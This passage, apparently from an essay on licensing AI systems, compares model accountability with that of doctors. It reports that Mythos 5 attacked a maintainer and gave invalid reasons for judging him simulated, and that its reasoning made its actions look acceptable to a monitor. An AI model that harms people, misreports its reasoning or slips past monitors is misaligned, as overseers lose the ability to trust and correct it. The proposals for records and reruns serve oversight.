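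Human licence holders can also be made to explain themselves. A medical board can ask a doctor why he ignored a test result and compare his answer with the records. A model can give an explanation too, but it may not accurately describe what happened. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer it had attacked was real, it often gave invalid reasons for concluding that he was simulated. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which a human programmer might just as well have written. All the clearly invalid reasons they found, from any of the models, supported the conclusion that he was not real.

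This can mislead automatic monitors as well as investigators. In a separate incident that Anthropic analysed, its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning made them look acceptable. A licence should therefore require the company to keep records of what the system received and did, and to let investigators rerun the case on a copy. Investigators can change one fact in the rerun, which a medical board cannot do with a doctor's consultation. The Institute did this when it edited the summary and checked whether the attack continued.
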